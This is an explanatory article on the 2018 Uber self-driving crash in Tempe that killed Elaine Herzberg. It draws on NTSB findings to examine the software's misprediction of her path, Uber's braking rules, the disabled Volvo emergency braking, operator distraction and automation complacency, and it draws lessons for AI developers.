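# Safety culture failures behind the 2018 Uber self-driving death in Tempe, and their lessons for AI developers

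## What happened in Tempe on 18 March 2018?

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, 18 March 2018, a test car from the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel; her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Herzberg's death was the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.

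The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the crash for twenty months. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest public account of the crash and of the organisation testing the car. The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and traced the contributing failures at Uber to an inadequate safety culture. Safety culture means the shared values, attitudes and competencies that shape how an organisation manages safety.

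### Uber's self-driving division

Uber began in 2009 as a business that matched passengers with drivers through a phone app, and rides were still its main source of revenue at the time of the crash. In 2015 it set up a separate division for self-driving cars, the Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), with headquarters in Pittsburgh. Company officials told investigators that ATG had started with 40 employees, and by March 2018 it had more than 1,000, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. ATG did its core development in Pittsburgh and San Francisco, its research in Toronto and its vehicle work in Detroit, and its Tempe site was for operating the cars on the road.

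The Tempe centre had 40 test cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors, whom Uber called flight managers. With more than six operators per car, it could keep the fleet out for most of the day and night. The operators worked in ten teams, the earliest starting at 5 a.m. and the latest finishing at 3:30 a.m. They attended a daily briefing on software changes, and after each shift they spent ten or fifteen minutes going over the drive with a supervisor. The cars also carried Uber passengers until November 2017, when ATG stopped this to concentrate on development and testing, so by March 2018 the centre produced only data for the engineers.

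Much of the driving was repetitive. ATG tested on five routes in the Tempe area, and Vasquez's route that night was an 11.2-mile loop that included the city's downtown. The fleet had covered it about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the software in control.

ATG's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents, across all its sites, between September 2016 and March 2018 in which a test car was under computer control. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In one, the test car hit a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane, and in another, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. In the remaining two, a passing pedestrian vandalised the car. This count, which appears mild for a fleet of that size, includes only incidents involving contact. It leaves out interventions, in which the human takes control from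 the software before any contact occurs.

### The car and its operator

ATG's Volvo XC90s were ordinary production SUVs to which it had added an automated driving system (ADS). The ADS consisted of sensors and software that carried out the whole driving task on mapped routes, including changing lanes, overtaking slow vehicles, turning and stopping at lights. The XC90 also came with factory-installed driver assistance, which helps a human driver but doesn't replace them. This included automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when it detects an imminent collision. ATG's installation switched Volvo's system off whenever the ADS was driving.

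Before the ADS could drive a route, ATG staff had to drive it by hand while the sensors mapped its kerbs, lane markings, signals, signs, gradients and buildings. On later trips the software compared sensor readings with this map to work out where the car was. Operators could not switch the ADS on outside the mapped routes. In Tempe, ATG also limited the ADS to 45 mph (72 km/h) and ruled out highways, heavy rain and snow, but it did not restrict testing after dark.

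The car's sensors were a lidar unit on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. The lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, covered more than 100 metres in every direction, and the radars reached up to 180 metres. ATG had removed the third row of seats to make room for the computers. A tablet on the dashboard displayed the route and let the operator log events, and a separate set of cameras filmed the road and the operator's face.

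All this was still in development, and the NTSB expected such a system to contain errors and reach its limits, as any unfinished product does. It thought automated driving was distinctive because of where the testing took place. ATG was looking for faults in its software on public roads, among people who had not agreed to take part, so the danger of any fault depended on what else protected those people. The NTSB's term for having several safeguards, each meant to catch what the others miss, is safety redundancy. A plainer term is layers of safety.

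Like Uber, frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) deploy systems whose failures they cannot list in advance, and expose people who never agreed to the risk. They might study Tempe because outside investigators examined Uber's self-driving programme at length after the death and recorded which safeguards it had removed and which it had never built.

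One layer in the Tempe cars was the operator, or "safety driver" in the press. By March 2018 each car carried only one. ATG's procedures gave that person four duties once the ADS was on:

- to monitor the road and the behaviour of the software;
- to take control in an emergency and avoid a collision;
- to keep both hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, so as to be able to do this fast;
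- to notice anything unusual, in the street or in the software, and report it through the tablet.

To take control, the operator only had to touch the brake or accelerator, turn the wheel, or push down a red knob on the centre console. The ADS could also hand back control automatically, with an audible alert, if it reached the edge of its map or a component failed.

New operators trained for at least three weeks, in a classroom, on a closed course and on the road. On the closed course they practised with motorised pedestrian dummies, some of which crossed where pedestrians should not. Vasquez, who was 44, had joined in June 2017 and passed every stage of the training. She had spent 152 hours in cars under computer control, had no disciplinary record, and had earned a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017.

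### The crash

Vasquez started her shift at 7:30 that evening, inspected the car, and took it onto public roads at about 9:20. About 20 minutes later, the ADS signalled that it was disengaging. She took the wheel and switched the ADS back on ten seconds later. It then drove continuously for 19 minutes, until the collision.

The car was on its second lap of the loop, heading north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand lane. It passed under a freeway bridge and came out of a long, gentle bend onto a short straight, doing about 44 mph where the limit was 45. The road was dry. It was dark, but five of the six street lamps near the crash site were working when the police arrived.

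Herzberg was coming from the car's left. A landscaped median about 71 feet (22 metres) wide divides Mill Avenue's two directions there, and in 2018 two strips of red brick crossed it in an X that looked like a footpath. Signs beside it told pedestrians not to cross there. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on, at the junction with Curry Road. She stepped off the median and walked east with the bicycle at her left side, across the start of two turning lanes and the left-hand through lane, into the path of the car.

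The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her until the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not brake for her. Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to turn the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), having slowed only for a right turn that its route called for at Curry Road. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

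The emergency call came in at 10 p.m., and the first police officers arrived four minutes later. Herzberg died at the scene, and Vasquez was unhurt. The next day ATG stopped testing on public roads at all of its sites.

### The investigation and the weight of the evidence

NTSB investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties, and their purpose is not to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame, according to the *Nature of investigation* section of the Code of Federal Regulations. A federal statute also keeps the board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages. When the board names a "probable cause", it is explaining how an accident happened and how to prevent another. Whether anyone committed a crime is a separate matter for prosecutors. The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They vote on the probable cause and on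 any changes to the staff's draft (NTSB, 2024). The board is separate from the Department of Transportation because it often has to examine the role of the department's own agencies, according to an NTSB brochure.

According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the agency takes on roughly 1,200 aviation cases a year, plus some 60 accidents on roads, railways, water and pipelines. It adds to its own resources by making outside organisations "parties" to an inquiry. In the Tempe case, the parties were Uber ATG, two Volvo companies and Arizona's transport department. Noah Zych, an ATG manager, sat in the working groups on Uber's operations and on the automated system. A Volvo adviser was also in the automated system group.

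The NTSB's rules partly address the concern that a company is helping to investigate itself. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, parties supply expertise and check the factual reports for accuracy, but they may not send lawyers or take part in the analysis or the writing of the final report. They can, however, submit proposed findings. Because Uber had the chance to correct the factual account of its own operations before publication, the unflattering parts of that account are hard to attribute to an investigator's misunderstanding.

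The best evidence for the last minutes of the drive comes from electronic records. Most of these came from Uber, which gave investigators the ADS data, the video and a playback of what the sensors had registered. The NTSB compared Uber's data on the car's motion with data from Volvo's own recorders, and the two agreed. Volvo's recorders held nothing on how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the NTSB could not check Uber's classification data against them.

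Recorded data also deserve more trust than recollection. For example, Vasquez told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. But the tablet had logged no input from her in the preceding 19 minutes, and the streaming company's records show that a program was playing on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.

The dashboard video needs careful interpretation, because investigators who went to the spot at the same hour a few nights later could see much further than it suggests. In the video, the street looks very dark, and Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the car reaches her. The official papers also contain minor errors. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the car had ten cameras and then describes eleven. That error is unimportant, but where the working papers and the final report differ,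 it is safer to rely on the final report.

What Uber's managers knew and wanted is harder to establish than what the car did. Leaked company documents are weaker evidence than the NTSB's findings. Those written before the crash are still useful, because the people who wrote them did not know it was coming and so had no reason to slant their words to suit it. But whoever leaked the documents chose which ones to release, and outsiders rarely see the replies.

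Employees who spoke to reporters anonymously rank lower still. Readers can't tell what these employees were able to see or whether they had fallen out with the company, and anyone who describes a programme after it has killed someone does so with hindsight. The anonymous accounts are more credible when several agree, and more so when a document supports them. They can't be set aside, because the NTSB wrote a good deal about the safeguards ATG lacked but very little about deadlines or commercial pressure, and most of the evidence on those subjects comes from leaks and unnamed employees.

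## Why did the car not brake?

The car's sensors had an unobstructed view of Herzberg and detected her in good time, and the ADS logged no fault during the drive. The problem began when the software had to predict where she was going. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber's own emergency rules then kept the car from braking. Volvo's AEB might still have braked, but it was switched off.

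### How the software mispredicted her path

The table condenses a timeline that the NTSB built from Uber's data. The first label came from the radar and all the later ones from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
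| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane; emergency recognised, braking held back |
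| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it) and its goal (a default assumption about where objects of that type go). It generally assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labeled "other", which it treated as stationary and ignored unless they were directly in the car's way.

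Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's history. The radar had already estimated Herzberg's speed when the lidar detected her 5.2 seconds before impact, but the software treated the lidar's reading as a new object of unknown speed. A second later it relabeled her as a vehicle and, with no history to go on, assumed she was stationary. After another 0.3 seconds it had enough readings to form a history, and its prediction changed to a vehicle driving up the left lane. The label then switched back and forth several times in about a second, and each switch erased the readings gathered since the last. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), a study of how to model responsibility for AI-based systems, also reports that each new label erased the information about her path, without which the software could not warn of a collision.

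The lost history is only part of the explanation. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", a fair guess for a woman pushing one. The software had a history throughout that second, yet it predicted that she would travel up the left lane, at right angles to the way she was walking. The NTSB cautions that the prediction drew on many factors beyond those in its table, but the default assumption about bicycles seems to have outweighed the sensor readings.

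The last two changes of label went wrong in another way. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software labelled her "other" again and so treated her as stationary. It planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds, it labelled her a bicycle again. By then she was in the car's lane, and the software raised the alarm because of where she was, not because it had ever predicted that she would cross.

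The label "pedestrian" might have helped, though less than one would expect. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict that someone would cross there, but only from their measured movement, and only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian from one reading to the next. The NTSB says that the design did not account for jaywalkers, but not why ATG left them out. One plausible reason is that goals came largely from the map, which shows the lanes vehicles will follow and the crosswalks people will use, but not where people might cross elsewhere.

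The NTSB is less clear about why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk in the factual part of its final report, but says in the analysis that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. The second explanation better fits the NTSB's description of the design, in which crosswalks affected the predicted path and there is no indication that they affected the classification.

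Other parts of ATG knew that people cross roads where they shouldn't. Operators had practised for jaywalkers in training, and Vasquez and others told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely. The city of Tempe later counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours on this stretch of Mill Avenue, which has no sidewalk, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. The NTSB criticised ATG for not adequately managing the risk created by its software's foreseeable limitations, rather than for having unfinished software.

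The NTSB's timeline does not support the account in *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), which treats the crash as a badly handled trade-off between accuracy and speed. In that account, the sensors disagreed and the car spent more than six seconds failing to decide whether a pedestrian was in its path. The timeline shows that from 5.2 seconds before impact, the changing labels all came from one sensor, the lidar. At every step until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software produced a definite prediction that put her outside the car's path. A rule for resolving doubts faster would have had little effect, because the software did not register its predictions as doubtful.

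Prediction of this kind remained unreliable elsewhere in the industry. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Cruise's software had predicted that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. Instead she stopped in a traffic lane, where another vehicle hit her before the Cruise car did. The paper argues that sensors and fast reactions only make safety possible, and that a car must also classify and track objects reliably when something unusual happens.

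### Two decisions that press accounts merged

Many accounts of the crash say that Uber had "disabled emergency braking", without distinguishing between a set of rules in Uber's own software and the switching off of Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 distinguished Volvo's functions from Uber's own emergency braking. It stated that Volvo's functions were off whenever the computer was driving. In a separate passage on Uber's software, it gave the company's explanation that emergency braking manoeuvres were "not enabled", to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. Fortune (2018) applied that explanation to Volvo's system on the day the report was released, and Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) did the same a day later. A survey of AI safety research, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026),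 still does not distinguish the two systems. On the braking, it says only that the software failed to trigger it in time and that "emergency braking was disabled".

ATG made the two decisions for different reasons, and reversing either would have left the other in force. The final report corrected the time at which the system recognised the emergency from 1.3 to 1.2 seconds before impact, and the threshold for emergency braking from 6.5 to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²). It also shows that an alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, although the preliminary report said that the system was not designed to alert the operator.

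### Uber's rules for emergencies

ATG classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required the car to brake harder than 7 m/s², or required the braking to build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Braking at 7 m/s² slows a car by about 16 mph every second. The rate at which braking builds up is called "jerk". At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 m/s².

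When the software recognised an emergency, it began what ATG called action suppression. It held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and computed another path. It did not alert the operator with a sound or light when this second began.

If braking within the two limits could still avoid the collision, the car then braked up to those limits. Otherwise, the software sounded an alert and started slowing the car gradually, even though braking up to the limits could have made the collision less severe.

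The first of these outcomes must have been rare. ATG defined an emergency as a situation the car could not resolve within the limits, and after another second of driving towards an obstacle, it would need to brake even harder. The car could avoid a collision within the limits after the delay only if the obstacle had moved, the software had found another path or the first measurement had been wrong. If the hazard was real and persisted, the system therefore issued an alert, slowed the car gently and left any further action to the operator.

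ATG told investigators that it introduced action suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres to avoid hazards that weren't there. The worry was reasonable, because sudden braking for no visible reason makes the driver behind more likely to hit the car, and being hit from behind was already the most common kind of incident in ATG's records. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may make technical sense in a system still under development. An engineers' email from November 2017 is relevant to whether false alarms were ATG's only concern.

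After the delay, the rules withheld hard braking because the crash had become unavoidable. False alarms are a much weaker justification for this than for the delay itself, because the software had by then spent a second checking the hazard and a false alarm was less likely. The NTSB concluded that withholding hard braking in this way increased the risk of testing on public roads. Even when a car cannot stop in time, hard braking can greatly reduce its speed at impact, which may decide whether a pedestrian survives.

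### Volvo's automatic braking

Volvo had given ATG the access it needed to shut down Volvo's driver assistance automatically. The press learned of the shutdown within days of the crash. Claims Journal (2018) reported in March that Aptiv, which supplied the radar and camera for Volvo's system, wanted the public to know that its technology had not failed, because Uber had disabled it. The article added that Uber may have been following standard practice among companies developing their own driving software.

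ATG and Volvo gave the NTSB the same two reasons. Volvo's and ATG's radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if Volvo's AEB and the ADS both tried to brake. Uber officials told Streetsblog (2019) more generally that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver, and that ATG could not at the time build its own system on top of Volvo's braking.

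Both problems were real but solvable. Two systems sending competing commands to the same brakes could be dangerous in itself, but ATG and Volvo had fixed both problems by the time testing resumed in December 2018. Until then, ATG could have given its own software the braking abilities of the Volvo system it disabled, but the NTSB found that it had not. Volvo's AEB would brake to soften a crash, whereas Uber's software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, and with less than the car's full braking force.

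Volvo simulated the crash to estimate what its system would have done. It used the car's known position and speed and, guided by the video, tried 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, each with her walking in a straight line at a constant pace. The simulated system detected her as a collision risk at 50 metres. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because braking delayed its arrival long enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

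At 2.5 seconds, the simulated Volvo system was warning of a collision, while the Uber software driving the car had just predicted a bicycle moving up the next lane. The comparison is not quite fair to Uber, because the NTSB notes that the simulation assumed ideal sensor operation, whereas Uber's software was working with real sensor data. Volvo also had a commercial interest in the result.

Independent tests support the general finding more than the exact numbers. Thatcham Research, a British centre funded by motor insurers, drove a 2017 XC90 at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy crossing with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. According to *Fatal Uber self-driving crash would have been avoided* (2018), Thatcham tested in the dark, which answers the objection that a camera might miss a pedestrian at night. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing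 programme, found that another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph).

The Tempe car was going faster than that. It was also at or slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was specified to handle pedestrians and cyclists. The NTSB gives the system's maximum speed reduction as 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. Slowing by 28 mph from 43 mph would leave an impact speed of 15 mph, which is hard to reconcile with the simulation's worst result of under 10 mph. Even so, Volvo's AEB would very probably have made the impact much slower and may well have prevented it.

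The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar judgement in August 2018. Its chief research officer, David Zuby, said that Volvo's system would have prevented or mitigated the crash. Claims Journal (2018) quoted the institute's report as saying that Uber had "decided to forgo a safety net". Zuby's criticism is fair, but it leaves out the braking rules in Uber's own software.

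### A calculation of what earlier braking could have done

The speeds recorded in the NTSB's timeline allow a rough estimate of how much those rules mattered, though the estimate is not an NTSB finding.

At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second (m/s). Based on its recorded speeds, it travelled about 22.3 metres from then until the impact. To stop from a speed *v* within a distance *d*, a car must brake at *v*²/(2*d*), or about 8.4 m/s² in this case. That was above Uber's limit of 7 m/s² but below the 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², that the Tempe police calculated for this car on this road. The car could therefore in principle still have stopped in time, but only by using almost its full braking force with virtually no delay.

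If the software had instead braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, the impact speed would have been the square root of *v*² − 2*ad*, where *a* is the deceleration. That is 7.8 m/s, or about 17.5 mph. But Uber's jerk limit allowed braking to build at only 5 m/s³. At that rate, the car would have reached Herzberg after about 1.23 seconds, before its deceleration reached 7 m/s², and hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, ATG raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit, the car would have reached 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds and hit her at about 23 mph.

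These numbers can be compared with estimates of how a pedestrian's risk of death rises with impact speed. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes involving people aged 16 and over, weighting the data to correct for the excess of severe cases. They estimated that the risk of death reaches 10% at 31.3 mph, 25% at 36.8 mph and 50% at 42.3 mph. The IIHS summary of the study, *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), puts the risk at 20 mph at 1%. Tefft's *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), based on US crashes from 1994 to 1998, estimates higher risks at these speeds, with 10% at 24.1 mph, 25% at 32.5 mph and 50% at 40.6 mph.

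The next table shows the approximate risk at each calculated speed. The risks are estimated from the points published for each curve, using values between those points and, in the lower rows, values below them.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed | Risk of death, Monfort and Mueller | Risk of death, Tefft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for the emergency (what happened) | 39 mph | about 34% | about 45% |
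| Building at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph | about 18% | about 31% |
| Building at 20 m/s³, up to 7 m/s² | 23 mph | about 2% | under 10% |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17.5 mph | about 1% | under 10% |

The percentages are averages over many people and vehicles, so they don't show Herzberg's own chances. Monfort and Mueller found that taller front ends, like those of SUVs, were associated with more deaths, but the association was not statistically significant. In Tefft's data, a 70-year-old faced about the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit 11.8 mph faster.

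The speeds also have a margin of error, and the main simplifications make braking look less useful than it would have been. The calculation for 5 m/s³ starts from no braking, but the car was already slowing gently for its right turn, and allowing for that lowers the 35 mph to about 31. The calculation also treats Herzberg as standing still. Braking at 7 m/s² at once would have delayed the car by about 0.4 seconds, in which a person walks more than half a metre. The damage was slightly to the right of the car's centre, so she had already passed the middle. She might have got clear, although the bicycle makes this hard to say.

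The arithmetic also shows that the rules reinforced one another, and that a substantially slower impact required changing all three. If ATG had removed only the one-second delay, the ban on braking merely to soften a crash would still have kept the brakes off at 1.2 seconds before impact, since the limits made the collision unavoidable. The operator would have heard the alert a second earlier, which might have helped. If ATG had removed only that ban, hard braking would have begun 0.2 seconds before impact, with about three and a half metres left. Under the 5 m/s³ jerk limit, that would have reduced the speed by less than 1 mph. If ATG had removed both rules, the jerk limit would still have left an impact at more than 30 mph.

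The software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was still about 50 metres away. Had it predicted then that she would keep walking, the situation would not have met ATG's definition of an emergency, and ordinary braking could have stopped the car before it reached her. By the same kind of calculation, stopping from about 44 mph within both of Uber's limits takes around 42 metres, and the car was that far from her roughly 2.2 seconds before the impact.

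## Why was one inattentive operator the last safeguard?

Under ATG's braking rules, the operator had to handle real emergencies. On 18 March 2018, the operator was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and nobody else was in the car to notice.

### What the cabin video showed

The NTSB measured Vasquez's attention using footage from ATG's camera facing the driver's seat. The car was moving for 31.5 of the almost 39 minutes she spent on public roads before the crash. She was looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of that time, or nearly eleven minutes. In roughly the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final one began six seconds before the impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted five seconds.

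The operator's longest look away from the road came on the first lap, about 23.5 minutes before the crash. She looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same section of Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg. At 45 mph, a car covers a third of a mile in that time.

The video shows her taking a phone out of a backpack in ATG's garage and putting it at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. It does not show what she was looking at, but the NTSB used the direction of her gaze and the records of the television show streaming on her account to infer that it was the phone. The inference is strong because the tablet she said she had been attending to sat higher up.

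The NTSB ruled out fatigue and inexperience as factors. The operator had been at the wheel for only about 45 minutes that evening, including time in the garage. She had completed the test loop 73 times, which made up 18% of her driving hours for ATG.

### How much time an attentive driver had

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. It did not assume that such a driver would have spotted her as early as the radar did, because drivers in a bend mostly watch their own lane. The car left the bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 243 feet from the crash site, when she had just entered the left-hand through lane. From there, a driver scanning the road normally would have had her in view. The NTSB combined this timing with a police calculation that the car could stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds.

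That estimate is probably too low. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the whole 2.1 seconds of braking from the time left before the impact. But a car slows as it brakes, so stopping takes only about 21 metres, which a car at a steady 44 mph covers in 1.1 seconds. By this calculation, full braking could have started as late as 1.1 seconds before the impact, and the driver had about 2.8 to 4.5 seconds to react, less a few tenths of a second for the brakes to reach full force. Vasquez took about one second from looking up to turning the wheel.

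A driver who sees someone in the road brakes, but an operator also has to judge whether the car has detected the person and is about to brake by itself, as it usually does. Waiting to find out uses up some of the few seconds available. Ryan Kelley, a former operator in Pittsburgh, said that he liked to look at the tablet to see whether the car was going to stop, according to CityLab's *Self-Driving Uber Investigation Reveals Handoff Problem* (2018).

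Visibility was good enough for the estimate to hold. In a test at the same hour four nights later, a police officer driving the crash car could see a colleague with a bicycle at the edge of the road from 637 feet away. This is a best case, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for. But the NTSB found that nothing would have blocked an operator's view of Herzberg once the car was within 350 feet, and that the street lamps lit her path well enough.

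### Why people stop watching reliable machines

Psychologists had known for decades that people are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist studying why radar operators missed signals, had volunteers watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour.

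Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person. They then ask a person to check the machine's work and take over in situations they did not know how to automate. Those tend to be the hardest situations, and the person must handle them suddenly and out of practice. ATG's cars fitted this description closely because the operators had to watch for the jaywalkers that the software did not anticipate.

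Automation complacency is the decline in a person's monitoring of an automated system that rarely fails. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments and concluded that it arises when a person's other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not eliminate it. They explain it as a shift in how people allocate attention, learned from working with the system. Every check takes some effort, and with a reliable system nearly every check finds nothing wrong. People gradually check less, and because nothing bad happens, checking less seems justified.

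People monitor a system less well when it is more reliable. A supervisor who sees a failure every ten minutes knows why watching matters, but one who sees a failure once in several months has almost no evidence that it does. Consistency has a similar effect. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people caught far fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. A 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley also listed reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation.

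Complacency can therefore cancel much of the benefit of better software. Suppose engineers make a system ten times less likely to fail, but the operator, who now sees few failures, goes from missing 5% of them to missing 34%. The number of failures nobody catches then falls by only about a third. The 5% is invented for illustration, but some of the benefit is lost whenever the operator pays less attention because the software has been doing well.

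Ian Bennett, a former operator who worked in Pittsburgh from 2016 to 2017, told CityLab that it was hard to stay fully vigilant when nothing unusual happened for months, especially as the car's performance improved.

Mackworth's finding that attention fades over a long watch fits Vasquez's behaviour badly. She had put the phone in place before leaving the garage, and her longest look away came only about fifteen minutes after she reached the public road. Learned carelessness fits better, since she had already spent 152 hours in cars under computer control. But most of the experiments studied people dividing their attention between tasks assigned by the experimenters, whereas Vasquez was watching a television show. The NTSB called her 26.5-second look away a clear example of deliberate distraction, but it also called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

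The two views are compatible, since someone may decide to break a rule because many uneventful hours have made breaking it seem harmless. The research shows that a company employing more than 250 people to do this job should have expected their attention to fall, in some cases by a lot, though it does not show that every operator in her place would have watched television.

ATG also had recent warnings from its own field. In May 2016, a car with driver assistance that could steer and adjust its speed crashed in Williston, Florida. The NTSB found that the driver's inattention and over-reliance on the automation were part of the probable cause. In 2017 it recommended that six manufacturers develop better ways to detect and alert inattentive drivers. ATG was not one of the six, but its operators had the same problem.

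### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, each ATG test car carried two operators. One sat in the driver's seat, watching the road and ready to take over. The other sat in the front passenger seat and used a laptop to monitor the car's planned path and note unusual events. According to the NTSB, this co-pilot also called out road signs, helped with navigation and kept in touch with the base.

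In September and October 2017, ATG merged the two jobs. Vasquez, who had started in the passenger seat, began working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

ATG told the NTSB that it went from two operators per car to one for two reasons. A new dashboard tablet had made logging events simple enough for one person to do while monitoring the road, and the company could run more cars with one operator in each. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change let the same two people log twice as many miles.

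The tablet was simpler than the laptop, and while the car was moving it accepted only entries that needed one or two touches. But an operator in the driver's seat still had to look away from the road to make them, and ATG wanted entries made as soon after the event as driving conditions allowed. After an intervention, two icons appeared for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd but harmless behaviour by the software. ATG told operators to press one if possible, which meant logging the event within seconds of taking over the driving.

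One anonymous software engineer told Business Insider that the combined job was like watching a phone 10 to 15% of the time. The NTSB agreed in substance, finding that the tablet had made the work less complex but that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the one who remained.

The NTSB also counted the second operator as a layer of safety, both because they might spot a hazard and because their presence reminded the driver of the job. The reminder probably mattered more in this case. Even a co-pilot busy with a laptop, who might well have missed Herzberg, would almost certainly have noticed a television show playing on the console for forty minutes, and few people would start one with a colleague sitting beside them.

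ATG made the change despite some employees' safety concerns, according to a New York Times report summarised by Fortune (2018). Business Insider describes a worried email from an operator to Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG. Both accounts rest largely on unnamed people, but they are consistent with each other and with Bennett's on-the-record statement that it was easy to grow complacent without a second person watching the road.

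The operators' working conditions probably made it harder to stay attentive. Former operators told CityLab that they worked shifts of eight to ten hours, driving repetitive loops with few breaks. A former engineer quoted by Business Insider said the operators felt that they were driving in circles and that their feedback changed nothing. People who believe their reports make no difference have less reason to keep watching for problems to report.

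There is less evidence about other companies. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) names General Motors' Cruise as a company that used two operators, but it describes practice in November 2019, twenty months after the crash. Whether using one operator is reckless depends on how often the software fails and what other safeguards are in place. ATG's failure rate made it badly placed to switch to one operator. Fortune reported that for more than a year before the crash, its cars had failed more often than its competitors' cars. They appear to have failed rarely enough on a familiar loop for an operator to stop watching, but too often to be safe without supervision.

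### Cameras that supervisors rarely checked

ATG could have checked whether its operators were watching the road. The camera that later gave the NTSB its 34% figure had been recording all along, but the company told the NTSB that its managers reviewed the videos infrequently, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. ATG could not say how often they reviewed them, because it kept a record only when they found a violation.

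Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the company's phone rules. ATG dismissed nine of them and gave the other nine remedial training, although the NTSB found that the company's disciplinary scheme put any physical use of a phone while operating a test car in the most serious category, punishable by dismissal.

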